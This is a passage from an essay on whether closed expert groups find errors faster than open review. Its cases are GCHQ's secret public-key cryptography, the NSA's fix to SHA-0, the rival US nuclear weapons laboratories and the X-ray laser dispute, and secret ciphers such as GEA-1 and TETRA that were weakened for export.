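The last lead in the table is probably too short, because Malcolm Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. In a much-repeated story, he found it by looking for a mistake. According to Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, Williamson, an old school friend of Cocks, did not believe the scheme could work. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours trying to find the flaw. "Essentially I failed," he told Singh, but he found another solution.

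The story is Williamson's recollection from some 25 years later, and the documents partly support it. Williamson (1974), *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, is dated two months after Cocks's report, which fits the story, but it mentions no search for a flaw. Its scheme, in which three messages go back and forth, also differs from the one in Singh's account. Ellis wrote that some time later Williamson arrived at the simpler exchange that Diffie and Hellman published. In that exchange, the two sides agree on a base x and a modulus q. One side picks a secret a and sends x^a, the other picks a secret b and sends x^b, and both can then calculate their key, x^(ab).

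In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) explained that the paper was late partly because he had come to "doubt the whole theory", as he had no proof that the method was secure. He suspected a flaw in one of his own improvements and asked colleagues to find it. He also regretted lacking the background to understand the open research on how hard the relevant calculations are. So people at GCHQ did check each other's work seriously, without any prospect of public credit. But Cocks's scheme was sound, so we can't infer from this episode how quickly GCHQ would have caught a real mistake.

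### Why GCHQ did not use it

GCHQ studied how to build the system and decided that it cost too much. In an interview with the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks called this decision correct for its time. The aim had been to save money on delivering keys, and the method would have needed special hardware and still been slow. Williamson was more optimistic in 1976. He guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes per exchange to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough for 28 DES keys. That is far too slow for a conversation, but it might have been acceptable for a key that a headquarters changes once a day.

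Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that the British had the mathematics but never understood why it mattered. An army is a hierarchy whose units already have arrangements with each other, whereas businesses and private people often need to deal with strangers. Schneier overstates this when he writes that the British did not see their invention as a solution to managing keys, since Ellis started from that problem. His argument is stronger for digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message and which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976. In December 1977 Ellis was still reporting that many people feared impostors might make the British method unusable, and signatures would have solved much of that problem.

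The British also underestimated the competition. After Diffie and Hellman described the general idea in June 1976, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that they had little notion of how to make it work. Bomgardner notes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, that Diffie and Hellman worked it out a month later. Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block their patent, but his managers overruled him. According to Singh, when Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked about the invention, Ellis replied that "you people did much more with it than we did". Ellis wrote in his own classified memo on the meeting that he had refused to discuss the matter, but his employers would have wanted him to write that.

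### The repair of SHA-0

In the 1990s, the NSA found a mistake in something it had already released, which no closed group did in either of these leads. The NSA had designed a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, here of 160 bits. People use such fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file, so it must be practically impossible to find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. Finding a collision for a 160-bit function by brute force takes about 2^80 steps.

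The US government published the function as a standard in 1993 and replaced it in 1995 with a version that differed only in adding a one-bit shift to the step that expands the message. The NSA said the change corrected a flaw that weakened security, but did not say what the flaw was. Cryptographers now call the two versions SHA-0 and SHA-1. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a method for finding collisions in SHA-0 in about 2^61 steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than brute force requires. The method relied on the fact that bits in different positions did not mix when SHA-0 expanded the message, and the added shift made them mix.

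Here the closed group was clearly faster. The NSA noticed a fault in its own published work within two years. Outsiders needed five, even though for the last three they could see from the repair where to look. The NSA may have had a different weakness in mind from the one the French found, but the repair stopped the French attack. The repair also reached the people who relied on the function, whereas IBM's knowledge did not reach the users of FEAL. The function's users learned that they should switch, but not why, so anyone designing a similar function could still make the same mistake.

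As with DES, the NSA had fixed one weakness early and left another for outsiders to find. In 2005 Chinese cryptographers published a faster-than-brute-force attack on SHA-1 as well, and in 2017 researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced an actual collision. It was also easy for the NSA to be candid about the fault in 1995, because the standard was only two years old and easy to replace, and nobody's career depended on the missing shift.

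### Why a closed group might be quicker

The simplest explanation for these leads is that most of the experts worked in the closed groups. NIST notes in its retrospective that very few cryptographers worked outside military and intelligence organisations in the 1970s. Quist explains the success of the Manhattan Project in a similar way. If this explanation is right, a lead should shrink once universities train their own experts, and DES did a lot to help them do so by giving academics a serious cipher to practise on. The lead on differential cryptanalysis lasted 16 years and the later one on SHA-0 only three to five, which is consistent with this explanation, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

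A closed group can also read everything outsiders publish without publishing anything itself. Singh compares this to a one-way function, since information flows freely into the secret world but isn't allowed out. Ellis got his decisive idea from an old telephone company report because he read whatever he could find. But people with access to the literature don't always read it. Cocks told Chalkdust that there was never enough time to keep up with academic work, and that he found out about RSA from an issue of *Scientific American* one lunchtime. Later, as GCHQ's chief mathematician, he helped set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on the agency's problems, evidently because he thought the agency needed help bringing in outside knowledge.

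The third explanation is that people at GCHQ may be less embarrassed to show unfinished work. Cocks said that academics don't stand up at a seminar to present a half-baked idea they can't get to work, whereas people at GCHQ want the solution and don't much care who finds it. If so, mistakes and dead ends should come to light earlier there. Kantrowitz expected nearly the opposite from secret projects, but he and Cocks may have been thinking of different kinds of work. Nobody at GCHQ had a budget or a factory that depended on Ellis's idea being right, and a mathematician can check a colleague's proof in an afternoon, which usually settles the argument. Cocks also had a major success in his first weeks, so he may not be the best judge of how GCHQ treated failure.

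### Joseph and Poznansky's model

A more formal argument for secrecy concerns ideas that an open organisation would never try. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) model a government agency with a researcher and a manager who want the same thing. An idea needs a pilot study before anyone knows whether it is worth using. Both the pilot and later use bring political harm, such as blame for waste or for an accident. Whoever makes a decision bears the full harm from it, and the other person bears only a fraction x of that harm.

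In an open agency the manager has to approve the pilot. Let λ be the chance that it turns out well enough to convince the manager, V the expected benefit in that case, k the cost of the pilot and c the cost of using the result. The manager refuses if k is greater than λ(V − c). In a secret agency the researcher can run the pilot without asking. The researcher then bears k, but the manager will later bear most of the blame for using the result, so the pilot is worth running if k is less than λ(V − xc). If both people face the same costs, and the idea is too doubtful to use without a pilot, secrecy makes the difference when

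$$\lambda(V - c) < k < \lambda(V - xc).$$

Suppose the chance of success is 20%, the benefit is 100, the cost of use is 50 and the bystander's fraction is 0.2. The manager approves pilots costing up to 10, but the researcher is willing to run those costing up to 18, so pilots costing between 10 and 18 happen only in secret.

In the model, secrecy works better for two kinds of idea. Some are so new that nobody can tell whether they would help or do harm, and others promise a great deal but need research that no manager wants to be responsible for. The model therefore predicts that secret agencies will abandon a larger share of their ideas after the pilot, and that the surviving ideas will include some radical successes. Joseph and Poznansky's example of a success is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The Air Force's leadership refused to fund its development properly, and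 the project went ahead only after supporters arranged to move it secretly to the CIA. The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate, however, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, while the plan was taking shape, and everybody suddenly took satellites seriously.

The GCHQ story doesn't fit the model. Ellis took his idea straight to his superiors, who had experts examine it, and thinking about number theory was not politically risky. The model therefore offers a separate reason for secrecy but does not explain the cryptographers' success.

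The model is a rather discouraging account of how errors come to light. A manager doesn't look into a secret pilot even if looking is free, because knowing the details would require stopping it, so only the researcher sees the results. The researcher will report them honestly in every case only if the harm from using a bad idea matters 1/x times as much to the researcher as to the manager, or five times as much in the example above. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots", who will do almost anything in research but don't want their country to rely on something that fails.

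Their example is Sidney Gottlieb, a chemist who ran MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, from 1953. His team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of them, the army employee Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window nine days later. The CIA investigated the case, and its director wrote Gottlieb a letter criticising his judgement, but nobody extended the inquiry to the rest of the programme. After nearly ten years, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful, and key parts of the work ended, as the model predicts.

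## The case for rivals inside the wall: the nuclear weapons laboratories

Gottlieb took nearly ten years to give up on MKULTRA, and no competing team could correct him sooner. Some defenders of secrecy would handle such cases with a second secret group. They argue that if this group sees the same evidence and gains by proving the first one wrong, there is little need to show anything to the public. The United States has tried this since 1952 with two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California.

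### Why the United States built a second laboratory

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs. After the war Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked there, and others thought it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The government founded Livermore to compete with it. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore's charter was to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos, partly to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. In the model of waiting times, the government was funding a second laboratory to keep the correlation between checkers low.

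Livermore's first few designs failed when it tested them in 1953 and 1954. Los Alamos scientists were gleeful, according to a history article from their own laboratory, because the press had wrongly credited Livermore with the first hydrogen bomb test. But Livermore soon improved. In 1956 Teller shocked a naval conference by promising a one-megaton warhead for submarine missiles within five years, less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon that powerful. Livermore delivered it, so officials who later heard extravagant promises from Teller had some reason to take them seriously.

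The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. In each one, separate teams designed a warhead to meet the same military requirements. Each team worked with its own branch of Sandia, a third laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts. The best designs went on to engineering, a prototype and an underground nuclear test. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and when one failed, the laboratories shared the results to find out why. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, because the tests, which the National Academies call "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", showed whether the designers were right.

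*Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, lists congressional support for competition among the pressures that shaped them, but also an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. That rule probably kept the laboratories different, which helps catch errors, but it must also have discouraged either one from repeating what the other had done. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, noted in *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992) that the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, kept the duplicate facilities to simulate competition between nations.

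A rival can also raise false alarms. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, and advised against building it because they thought it was unsafe. They were wrong, according to the Washington Monthly, and Los Alamos was insulted by the review. Such mistakes waste time and damage goodwill, but thorough reviewers will probably make some.

### After the tests stopped

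When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, weapons designers lost their main way of finding their errors. Congress later ordered the National Academies study to see how well review and competition were working without tests. All 14 committee members had security clearances, and they visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in 2014. They sent their questions ahead and relied on each laboratory to choose the speakers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the laboratories, paid for the study.

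The committee found that reviews had multiplied. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 a year, and about half of these include someone from another laboratory or from outside the weapons complex. Since 2003 the law has required red teams, whose members look for serious flaws, to examine the yearly assessment of each weapon. In 2008 the design laboratories added a process in which a team at one laboratory uses its own computer models to assess the other's weapons. The director of the laboratory under review chooses the issues, and the team reports to that director.

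These comparisons are useful because the two laboratories model the physics differently. They even use different equations of state for plutonium, which describe how its pressure depends on its density and temperature. When the models agree, both laboratories tend to trust the result. When they disagree, the scientists look for the reason, which is how they settled some long-standing differences about plutonium. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. The committee's co-chair, Paul Peercy, raised this problem at the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016). He said that the two sets of models give different answers and asked "which one is right?", a question that a nuclear test could once have helped to settle.

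A National Academies committee concluded that peer review at the laboratories was "healthy and robust" but that design competition was not. The laboratories had held no full competition since 1992. The closest they came was a study for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, in which each team criticised the other's paper design at a large meeting in front of government officials. The criticism improved both designs but left deep resentment. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype. The committee recommended that rivals first criticise each other's work privately, and that the government hold competitions in which engineers build a prototype that never enters the stockpile.

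The evidence for the good grade on peer review is weaker than the grade suggests. The National Academies committee found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. It attributed this partly to the quality of the designers and partly to people often finding their own mistakes while preparing for a review. The committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. But without nuclear tests, an error that every reviewer misses may stay in the warhead undetected, so the committee was unlikely to find many.

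The best examples of peer review at the weapons laboratories involve people from outside the rival laboratories. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error in a safety signal that Sandia's staff had missed in several in-house reviews. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The National Academies doubt that nuclear testing would have exposed many of the problems that reviews caught, so reviewers seem to do more than make up for the lack of tests. But they can't force anyone to act on their findings, and in some cases the Air Force or the Navy did not adopt the remedy they recommended, perhaps because of the cost.

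Peercy told the House Armed Services Committee that some of the study's outside reviewers had not fully supported its conclusions. The other co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, thought that the study committee had accommodated all their comments in the end. Outsiders cannot check either account, because the National Academies keep reviewers' comments confidential.

### The X-ray laser

The National Academies mention a "famous case" in which Los Alamos showed that a Livermore idea, the X-ray laser, was infeasible. Galison put it on his list of secret projects that open review would have ended. The plan was to surround a nuclear bomb in space with thin rods. The bomb's X-rays would make the rods emit narrow beams, each aimed at a Soviet missile, in the instant before the explosion destroyed the rods. The idea, known as Excalibur, helped to inspire the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence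 programme that President Reagan announced in 1983.

Livermore could test the laser only by exploding a bomb underground, which also destroyed the equipment. In December 1983 it reported a success. Its instrument measured the beam's strength by the brightness of a set of beryllium reflectors. By most accounts, a Livermore physicist named George Maenchen soon warned that the reflectors might also glow from the heat of the bomb. Nobody had calibrated the instrument for this, so it was unclear how much of the signal came from the laser. In August 1984 Los Alamos put a laser in one of its own tests, measured it in a different way, and saw little sign of a beam. After another apparent success at Livermore in March 1985, Los Alamos added the missing calibration to a test it was already preparing and found that the reflectors gave false readings.

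The rival laboratory clearly helped find the error, though someone at Livermore seems to have suspected it first, as Hanle did with Bothe's graphite. The explosion alone would not have revealed the error. A failed bomb is obvious in a test, but scientists had to infer the laser's power from the glow of a reflector, so an instrument error could make a failure look like a success.

How wrong Livermore was remains disputed. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) was fairly lenient. It agreed with the Department of Energy that the instrument had no "design flaw" as such, although it could not give its reasons in an unclassified report. It credited Livermore's own scientists with raising doubts about the accuracy of the data. The laboratory had presented its results to the SDI office in June 1985 and revised ones in July. GAO also interviewed the critics named in the press, who were participants in the programme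 or peer reviewers. They generally supported the programme, and none of them doubted that the laser had worked to some degree.

By some accounts, though, a senior Los Alamos manager had written to Livermore that he doubted anyone had demonstrated an X-ray laser. Stephen Libby, the programme's last manager at Livermore, told *Discover* for its article *X-ray Dreams* that the tests had produced "a robust X-ray beam" and that he could say nothing more. The National Academies' word "infeasible" is therefore stronger than the public evidence about the beam supports, but it may be a fair judgement of the weapon.

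### What Livermore told Washington

Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of weapons design at Livermore, complained instead that Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood were overselling the laser when they wrote to senior officials and briefed them directly. He drafted one letter to correct what Teller had told George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and another to correct what Teller had told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator. Both times the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff didn't send it.

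Batzel told GAO that Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misread Teller. He had no problem with the technical points in the letter to Nitze but objected that Woodruff was asking a diplomat for money. Woodruff did brief Nitze in person for about two hours, but left nothing in writing. Woodruff never got to give his views to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, or to William Casey, the head of the CIA.

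Woodruff asked for a new job in October 1985. In a grievance letter to the University of California, which managed the laboratory, he wrote that staying on would have lent his credibility to claims he thought were wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he also accused Batzel of demoting him to an entry-level analyst and keeping him out of sight. A university official called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". After a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI made the letter public, a member of Congress asked GAO to look into it.

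GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what the laboratory was saying through its official channel, which included Woodruff himself. The official statements turned out to be similar to most of the ones he had attacked. (The actual dates and energies are still secret, so the table gives them only in general terms.)

| What Teller or Wood told officials | Woodruff's objection | What the official channel said |
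|---|---|---|
| Keyworth, December 1983: three test measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | The agreement was only "solid qualitative" | Woodruff, January 1984: two of the three were in "excellent quantitative agreement" |
| Keyworth, December 1983: the laser was ready for engineering | Many physics questions were still open | Woodruff, January 1984: nobody could judge a weapon without more experiments |
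| Nitze, December 1984: Excalibur could reach its planned brightness in the foreseeable future | Not in this century at current funding | Similar dates, assuming budgets that never came |
| Nitze, December 1984: one device the size of a desk might destroy every Soviet land-based missile | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | Batzel, 1986: no data supported this, though none refuted it |
| Casey, April 1985: tests had reached a certain laser energy | They had not | The laboratory believed the figure until it corrected the results that summer |

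The first row is awkward for Woodruff, whose memo praised two of the results more warmly than Teller's letter had. But the desk-sized weapon was a version called Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly as a theoretical idea. In early 1985 Woodruff wrote, in a draft circulated only within Livermore, that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". Within weeks of Teller's letters, he and other managers were mentioning Super-Excalibur's far higher brightness goal in their own presentations. Teller's optimism had evidently spread to the official account, with Woodruff's help.

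GAO's comparison can't establish whether Teller was right, because GAO used the laboratory's official statements as the standard without checking them. If the whole laboratory was too hopeful, Teller's statements could match the official ones and still be wrong. Livermore scientists with specific knowledge of the programme gave GAO differing views. Most thought Wood's energy figure for Casey was correct if it was based on uncorrected results and measured at the laser instead of at the target, but some worried that it could be misunderstood.

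The Department of Energy had already asked John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, to investigate. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves, not for the laboratory. The officials who received the claims told Foster that they had not felt misled, though people who had been misled might well say the same. Dacey defended Batzel's right to keep Woodruff's objections off paper but granted that a fuller record of them would have been better.

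### From the press report to the budget cuts

In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that experts at Livermore and another weapons laboratory blamed false readings on a design error in a measuring device. Thirty members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test, code-named Goldstone, until the problem was fixed. The Pentagon refused, saying that the next test was the proper place to deal with problems from the last one (*Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*, Los Angeles Times).

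This argument is reasonable if the new instruments are good enough, and GAO agreed in 1986 that there was no need to wait. But press reports had suggested that further improvements to the device would not be ready until six months after Goldstone. GAO's response to those reports is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon's position was sensible.

The people who controlled the budget did not respond to the bad readings by slowing down. According to GAO, the SDI office was giving Livermore an extra $20 million for the X-ray laser in 1986, and the Pentagon wanted to transfer another $62 million to the weapons laboratories, most of it for Livermore. However, both GAO and the Department of Energy treated the laser as a research programme with open questions, for which more tests were the natural next step.

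Defenders can reply that the system worked in the end. Livermore revised its figures about a year and a half after the first misleading test, which is quick compared with the more than three years Bothe's error survived in Germany. The government cut the laser's budget sharply in 1988, cancelled the last planned test in 1992, and never put a useless weapon into orbit. Energy Secretary John Herrington even thought the public had heard too much, and said scientists should have such arguments "inside the lab", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

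The rival laboratory probably doesn't deserve all the credit for this. The cuts came about three years after Los Alamos had confirmed the false readings, and by then journalists, members of Congress and the GAO had become involved. Outsiders had also found a more basic problem without seeing any secret data. In 1984 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the Soviet Union could build missiles whose engines burned out before the missiles left the atmosphere. X-rays don't travel far through air, so the laser would have had almost no time to hit them. Teller's answer was the far more powerful Super-Excalibur, which nobody had tested.

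If the accounts of Maenchen's warning are right, detection therefore took months. Livermore accepted that there was an error in the summer of 1985 and promptly told the SDI office. The correction was slower to reach the people who had heard the original claims. Livermore changed the briefing that Wood had given to Casey, but GAO mentions no second visit to tell Casey about the change.

### What a rival needs

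Los Alamos could check Livermore's claim because it could see the results. It also had its own budget and nuclear tests, so it could repeat the measurement without Livermore's permission. A rival that saw only finished reports would have had much more trouble finding the mistake, because it was in the raw readings.

Los Alamos apparently lacked an equally good route to the people who decided funding. Its manager complained to Livermore, while Teller could talk to the President. The reviews that the laboratories introduced in 2008 do not obviously solve this. The visiting team reports only to the director whose weapons it is examining, and the results do not affect anyone's funding. The National Academies see this as a strength, since engineers talk more frankly when there is "no winner and no loser".

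A rival inside the wall should work well for what Kantrowitz called ordinary errors. It would have done little about the X-ray laser, because Batzel already knew what Woodruff thought and decided that it should not go to Washington on paper. For cherished errors, a rival has to be able to report to someone who does not depend on the programme's success. This creates more bad feeling of the kind that followed the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

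A rival also has to stay different. Suppose each laboratory misses a given flaw with probability q, and r is again the correlation between them. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + r\,q(1-q).$$

If two laboratories each miss one flaw in five and their misses are independent, they will both miss 4% of flaws. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, they will both miss 20%, and the second laboratory will catch nothing that the first missed. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the real correlation for the weapons laboratories.

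There are reasons to think it has been rising. The National Academies reported concerns that staff and managers now move between Los Alamos and Livermore, and that the government encourages the two to share computer codes. The University of California already managed both in the 1980s. After the 2016 hearing, Representative Jim Cooper asked whether reviews would suffer if the same people sat on both laboratories' boards. The co-chairs replied that the danger was avoidable as long as each director stayed vigilant. That relies on two directors who may have good reasons to want cheaper, shared tools.

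Even complete separation is no guarantee, since the wartime German and American reactor projects had no contact and still shared a wrong scattering value.

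## Secret ciphers after disclosure: can a few experts replace many outside checkers?

The weapons laboratories' designs are still secret, so outsiders can't count the flaws that both laboratories missed. Ciphers allow a better test, because governments and companies have designed many of them in secret, usually with a few expert reviewers, and outsiders later obtained and attacked some of the designs. If a few experts can replace many outside checkers, those outsiders should have found few flaws.

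### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, published a two-part article on military cryptography. It is famous for Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key within a day, but may need years to replace a stolen machine.

The principle is about relying on secrecy and does not imply that secret designs are worse. Fabien Petitcolas, who put the article online, notes that designers can keep their method secret as long as they design it as if it were public. Secrecy can help a little. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a wiki article, mentions that British codebreakers had trouble with the German Enigma machine because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

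Schneier made a much stronger claim in a newsletter passage that the blog post *Why openness is best* reproduces. He wrote that cryptographers had found flaws in every system he could think of that was developed in secret and later disclosed. He named two NSA designs among them, the Skipjack cipher and the Clipper protocol. This claim can be checked against the historical record.

### The record

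Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In the table, "64 → 40 bits" means a cipher takes a 64-bit key but an attacker needs only about 2^40 steps to break it. ETSI is the European body that sets telecommunications standards, and TETRA is its radio system for police forces, emergency services and industry.

| Cipher and use | Designer | Designed or fielded | Made public | Wait for a serious break | Weakness |
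|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1, mobile calls | European phone standards group | 1991 | 1999 | Months | 64-bit key, found in minutes on a PC with precomputed tables |
| A5/2, mobile calls (export) | Same group | Early 1990s | 1999 | Under a month | Breakable in real time |
| Crypto-1, transit cards | Mikron, now part of NXP | 1994 | 2007–08 | Months | 48-bit key, found in under a second |
| GEA-1, mobile data | ETSI's expert group | 1998 | 2011 in part, 2021 in full | None | 64 → 40 bits |
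| GEA-2, mobile data | Probably the same group | About 1999 | 2021 | None | 64 → 45 bits |
| TEA1, TETRA (commercial and export) | Philips Crypto, for ETSI | 1996–97 | 2023 | None | 80 → 32 bits |
| TEA2, TETRA (European police) | Philips Crypto, for ETSI | 1996–97 | 2023 | No break so far | No serious one known |
| TEA3, TETRA (police elsewhere) | ETSI's expert group | 1990s | 2023 | No practical break so far | Odd design choices |
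| TEA7, TETRA (successor to TEA1) | ETSI committee | 2022 | 2024 | Under a year | 192 → 56 bits |
| End-to-end encryption for TETRA | Industry group | Unclear | 2025 | None | 128 → 56 bits in one version |
| Skipjack, phones and data cards | NSA | 1993 | 1998 | No break of the full cipher | Attack on 31 of 32 rounds |

"None" means that outsiders published the design and the break together, so the wait is zero only because of how they announced it, and the time they spent working is more informative. Midnight Blue, the Dutch security firm that broke TEA1, began the project in January 2021 and contacted the Dutch authorities that December, according to its website *TETRA:BURST*. Its three researchers needed less than a year to find flaws in a system that had been in use for about 25 years.

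Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) put much of their work into getting hold of the ciphers, because ETSI gave the specifications only to approved parties who signed a confidentiality agreement. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting*, describes how they bought an ordinary Motorola radio, took control of its main processor, and worked out the key protecting the hidden code by timing how long the chip took to decrypt data. A spy agency could have done the same or stolen the documents, so the confidentiality rules mainly kept out people who wanted to publish.

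### How GEA-1 fails

The break of GEA-1 most clearly shows the kind of mistake a secret cipher can contain. GEA-1 protected mobile internet traffic in the early 2000s. As a stream cipher, it turns the key into a long string of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and XORs this with the message. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues got the design from an anonymous source for their 2021 paper, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

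The cipher first scrambles the key and some public numbers into a 64-bit seed. It uses the seed to fill three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits, and then combines the output of all three to make the keystream. Since A is shorter than the seed, many seeds fill it with the same bits. The filling step uses only XORs, so an attacker can list exactly which changes to the seed leave a register the same. Counting no change at all, there are 2^33 such changes for A and 2^31 for C.

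These two lists should have almost nothing in common, but in GEA-1 they share 2^24 changes. Any of these leaves both A and C as they were, so the number of combined states the two registers can start in is only

$$\frac{2^{64}}{2^{24}} = 2^{40}.$$

The attacker first makes a sorted 44.5 GiB table of B's output from each of its 2^32 possible states. The attacker then goes through the 2^40 combinations of A and C, XORs the output of each with a known piece of keystream, and looks for the result in the table. A match reveals the states of all three registers, and running the cipher backwards from there gives the key. The attack needs only 65 bits of known keystream, which are easy to get because many messages have predictable parts. The search took 25 minutes on average on four 64-core processors.

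To see whether this could have happened by chance, Beierle and colleagues built a million random versions of A and C. The two lists shared 2^5 changes in 1,490 of the versions, 2^6 in 366 and 2^7 in 86, and never more than 2^9. The counts fall about fourfold at each step. If that continues, an overlap of 2^24 would occur about five times in 10^15 tries. *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), a statement from CASA, the Bochum research cluster behind the project, compares this to getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row.

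### Weak on purpose

The designers of GEA-1 almost certainly knew about the weakness. ETSI's experts had spent 429 working days on the cipher, and their instructions required it to be exportable. French decrees of 1998 relaxed some restrictions on ciphers that anyone could break by trying at most 2^40 keys. The evaluation team reported that GEA-1 was exportable and adequately secure. Since nobody had missed the weakness, GEA-1 is not evidence that closed groups are slow to find errors.

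The same goes for several other rows of the table. A5/2 was the export version of A5/1. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key and compresses it into a 32-bit register, which cuts the number of keys by a factor of about 280 trillion. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed that the key reduction was a condition of export. He said his committee learned of the reduction only when the experts delivered the cipher, and that government authorities had helped with the design.

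TEA2 is the clearest evidence that secrecy did not cause this weakness. According to Crypto Museum's *TEA1* and *TEA2*, the same Dutch company designed both ciphers for ETSI in 1996 and 1997. The designs are very similar, and both stayed secret until 2023. European police forces paid for TEA2 and were its intended users. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in it, so the designers could evidently make a decent cipher in secret when their customers wanted one.

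Secrecy did keep TEA1's users from learning that its key had been shortened to 32 bits. Manufacturers knew, but power companies and railways thought they were buying 80-bit security. Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

The pattern has continued. ETSI (July 2023) recommended end-to-end encryption, an extra layer on top of the radio's own, as the remedy for TEA1. Midnight Blue then extracted one such system from a popular Sepura radio. The team's summary for the Dutch hacker camp WHY2025 (2025) reports that one version cut its 128-bit key to 56 bits, and that attackers could insert false voice messages into encrypted channels. A summary of a talk at CCC, the German hacker association, describes a practical attack on TEA7, which takes a 192-bit key but gives only 56 bits of security. ETSI's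 *Additional security measures introduced in TETRA standards* (2026) now lists TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 as ciphers with reduced keys for export, so buyers who read the standards can at least find out about them.

### Honest mistakes

The weakness in GEA-2 seems to be a real error, and CASA considers it unintentional. GEA-2 followed GEA-1 by about a year, after governments had relaxed the export rules. It added a fourth register and removed the suspicious overlap, but Beierle and colleagues still broke it in about 2^45 steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than its 64-bit key should require. The four registers never mix, so the equations that connect them to the keystream stay fairly simple. The attack is harder to use than the one on GEA-1 because the attacker has to know 1,600 bytes of keystream.

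Crypto-1, which protected transit cards in London and the Netherlands, was worse. Its 48-bit key was already short in 1994. The cipher also computed its output from only every second bit of its register, so attackers could work on the odd and even bits almost separately. Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands reverse-engineered the chip in 2007 and 2008 and soon had working attacks. The manufacturer sued unsuccessfully to stop the Dutch group from publishing.

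The most instructive honest mistake is in TETRA itself, outside the secret ciphers. Each radio uses the network's time to make a fresh keystream for every message, so the keystream should not repeat for about 23 days. But the radio can't check that the time comes from a real tower. An attacker can record the encrypted form of a message m, then use a fake tower to set the radio's clock back to the moment of the recording. The radio then encrypts a new message m′ with the old keystream. XORing the two encrypted messages cancels the keystream and leaves m ⊕ m′. If the attacker can guess m′, perhaps because it is a routine signal, they can recover m. The attack works with any TEA cipher. Murgatroyd told Zetter that the researchers had shown ETSI three vulnerabilities it wasn't really aware of. In the revised standard, a radio should accept the time only after the network has proved its identity.

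The rules for setting the clock were always in the public part of the standard. Meijer and colleagues point out that anyone could have found the flaw without seeing the ciphers, and they suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged people from trying. That is plausible, since cryptographers like to study complete systems, but it is also possible that few academics cared about police radios. Either way, publishing this part of the standard didn't help for some 25 years because hardly anyone checked it.

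### A dispute over TEA3

Insiders and outsiders judged TEA3 differently. Its lookup table gives the same output for two different inputs, which is unusual and looks like either a mistake or sabotage. An unnamed cryptographer told Zetter that the repeated output strongly suggested a deliberate backdoor and predicted a published attack within six months or a year. Murgatroyd had asked cryptographers working for the British government, who said that it did not weaken the cipher, but Zetter replied that of course they would say so.

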